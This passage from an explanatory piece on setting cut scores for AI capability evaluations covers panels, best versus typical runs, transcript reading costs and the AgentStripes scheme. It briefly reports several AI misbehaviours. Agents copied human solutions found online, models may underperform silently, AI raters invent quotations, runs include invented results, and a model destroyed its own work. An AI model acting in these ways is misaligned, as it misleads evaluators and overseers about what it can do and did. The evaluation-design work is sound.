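A panel asked to classify only current models' runs might rate none of them Independent. There would then be no cut score to calculate, as happened with some panelists in the trial for the national writing assessment.

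Human professionals can supply better work, but including it may leave a wide gap between the human and model scores. Suppose the best model run scores 52, the weakest human sample scores 71, and the panel classifies all the human work, but none of the models' work, as Independent. Any cut score between 52 and 71 fits these judgments equally well. The panelists might also be recognizing who did the work instead of judging its quality.

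Staff can fill the gap with work by junior engineers and with projects stopped after three days instead of five. They can also include a model's run that an experienced engineer has spent a few hours repairing. The repaired run would test the level description well, because the engineer's notes would record how much help the run had needed.

If most samples near the boundary come from people, the cut score may not suit models well. A human project that scores 63 may have a few ordinary weaknesses, while a model's run with the same score may combine excellent code with one invented result. Once models produce work near the cut score, staff should check whether panelists judge it differently from human work with the same score, and repeat the exercise if they do.

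The opposite problem occurs when tasks are too easy. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit on the model's abilities. It concluded that finding the limit through testing alone would require developing more hard tasks. On a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. Panels could judge such choices well, so tasks that require them would be better candidates than more coding problems with clear numerical targets.

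### Best runs and typical runs

Whether a model meets a capability threshold can depend on how many of its runs must succeed. One success might be enough, because the threshold concerns what the model can do. Suppose 20% of a model's runs are Independent. In eight attempts, the chance of at least one Independent run is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the model would usually pass if only one were required. It would fall far short if half its runs had to be Independent.

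In one of Anthropic's tests, each model made eight attempts at analyzing and designing RNA sequences, a task that 57 people had also done. Anthropic set two benchmarks, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score, and compared each model's mean with both. Mythos 5.1's mean prediction score passed only the lower benchmark, but one of its eight runs beat the best human score.

Whether to judge a model by its typical runs or its best run should depend on what the threshold is for. If a company wants to hand projects to a model without checking every result, typical runs matter. If one success could do serious harm, the evaluator should consider the best run, especially when a user could recognize it among the failures. In research engineering, recognizing the good run may take almost as much skill as doing the work, which is a reason to use typical runs.

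The number of attempts affects the result of any rule based on the best run. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 34% chance of at least one success in eight attempts and a 99% chance in 100. More computing time or better tools could also improve every run, so the determination should state the conditions it applies to. Models may also underperform without any indication in their output, and a panel can judge only the work it receives.

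### The cost of reading

If a transcript and its product take three hours to read, 14 panelists would need 50 × 3 × 14 = 2,100 hours to read all 50 samples. That is 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, per panelist, and the second panel would double the total to 4,200 hours. METR had 10 business days of access for its tests of Mythos 5.1 before release, so neither panel could do this much reading for each new model.

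It would not have to, because the developer can reuse the cut score until the tasks or level descriptions change. Splitting the samples among the panelists would save more time. If four of the 14 panelists read each sample, a panel needs 600 hours, or about 43 per person. In the invented example, most of the uncertainty comes from differences in how strict the panelists are, so a panel's standard error would rise only from 2.1 points to roughly 2.4. Staff would have to assign the samples at random and use a mixed model, since a sample could otherwise look weak just because strict panelists read it.

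AI summaries could save even more time. If panelists read the product and a summary of the transcript in one hour, the total falls from 600 hours to 200. Software can confirm that every quotation in a summary appears in the transcript, which matters because AI raters sometimes invent quotations. But this check can't find what the summary leaves out.

People therefore need to read some transcripts in full. Suppose the summaries hide a serious fault in 5 of the 50 samples. An audit of 5 randomly chosen samples would have only a 42% chance of including at least one of these. An audit of 15 would have an 85% chance, but would take each auditor 45 hours. Staff should also have a few panelists classify the audited samples from the full transcripts. If panelists consistently assign higher levels from the summaries than from the transcripts, the cut score will be too low, even when every statement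 in the summaries is true.

### When the product and the transcript disagree

Someone who reads the transcript may reach a different verdict from someone who sees only the product. In its August 2025 study of software changes, METR found that some agents had located the human programmer's solution online, and it excluded those runs. The resulting code might have been usable, but it was poor evidence that the agent could solve the problem.

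A transcript can also make good work look worse than it is. An agent might try the same failing command 20 times before finding a correct solution, and a panelist might rate the work lower for this even though a team leader would care only about the result. Human professionals make false starts too, but records of their work seldom show all of them.

Panelists could classify the product and record its level before opening the transcript. That level would stand unless the transcript showed one of a few faults staff had listed in advance, such as copying the solution, inventing a result or receiving help. These faults would work like the minimum scores in the nursing committee's rule, and considering only them would keep ordinary untidiness from influencing the cut score.

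The developer still has to decide whether some behavior should disqualify work whose result is sound. Anthropic mentions instances of Claude destroying its own work. An agent that deleted a week's files and then rebuilt them correctly might deserve the level Independent for its product, but few team leaders would want to leave it unsupervised. The run should count if the threshold is about ability, but if the developer will use the determination to decide how much supervision a model needs, it should probably report such behavior separately.

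### Fixed rules instead of a panel

Evaluators can also derive levels from fixed rules, without a panel setting a cut score. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that gives each released version of an AI agent from 0 to 7 stripes. AI judges rate 40 features from 0 to 3, such as whether the agent has a limit on how long it can run and whether it protects passwords. The scheme also records how strong the evidence is, from a statement in the documentation to independent testing. An agent earns one stripe for every 12.5 points of its weighted score, if it also meets the minimum requirements for that level. For example, it needs evidence from actual runs to earn more than two stripes.

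This combines compensatory and conjunctive scoring, and unlike a panel's holistic judgments, it lets anyone see which requirement kept an agent from the next level. But the stripes measure how well developers have built an agent, not how good its work is. An agent with excellent safety controls could have all seven stripes and still fail every week-long engineering task.

Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agents, using only their code and documentation. Seventeen agents earned one stripe and one earned two. The judges could not determine a level for the other 12 because they had not seen the necessary files.

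When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when they saw different evidence about the same agents. The rules always turn the same ratings into the same level, but the ratings depend on what the judges read. A work-sample panel that reads summaries of transcripts could have the same problem, so it should test whether its levels change when staff summarize a transcript differently.

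Someone also has to decide where each level begins under fixed rules. Naik and colleagues found that the minimum requirements determined the levels, not the weights in the score. They revised the rules after seeing the first results and state that they have not yet validated the levels. Equal steps of 12.5 points are simple, but no more likely than any other spacing to match real differences in how far people can trust an agent.

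A panel could help place those boundaries. Engineers could read the evidence about a range of agents and sort the agents into written levels without seeing their scores, and staff could compare the results with the stripes. Naik and colleagues cite a related check on another scheme, in which 15 people responsible for deploying AI in companies rated how ready agents were for use. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 with the scheme's combined score and at 0.41 with accuracy alone. That is good evidence that the combined score puts agents in a sensible order, but a correlation can't show what score is high enough for a company to deploy an agent.
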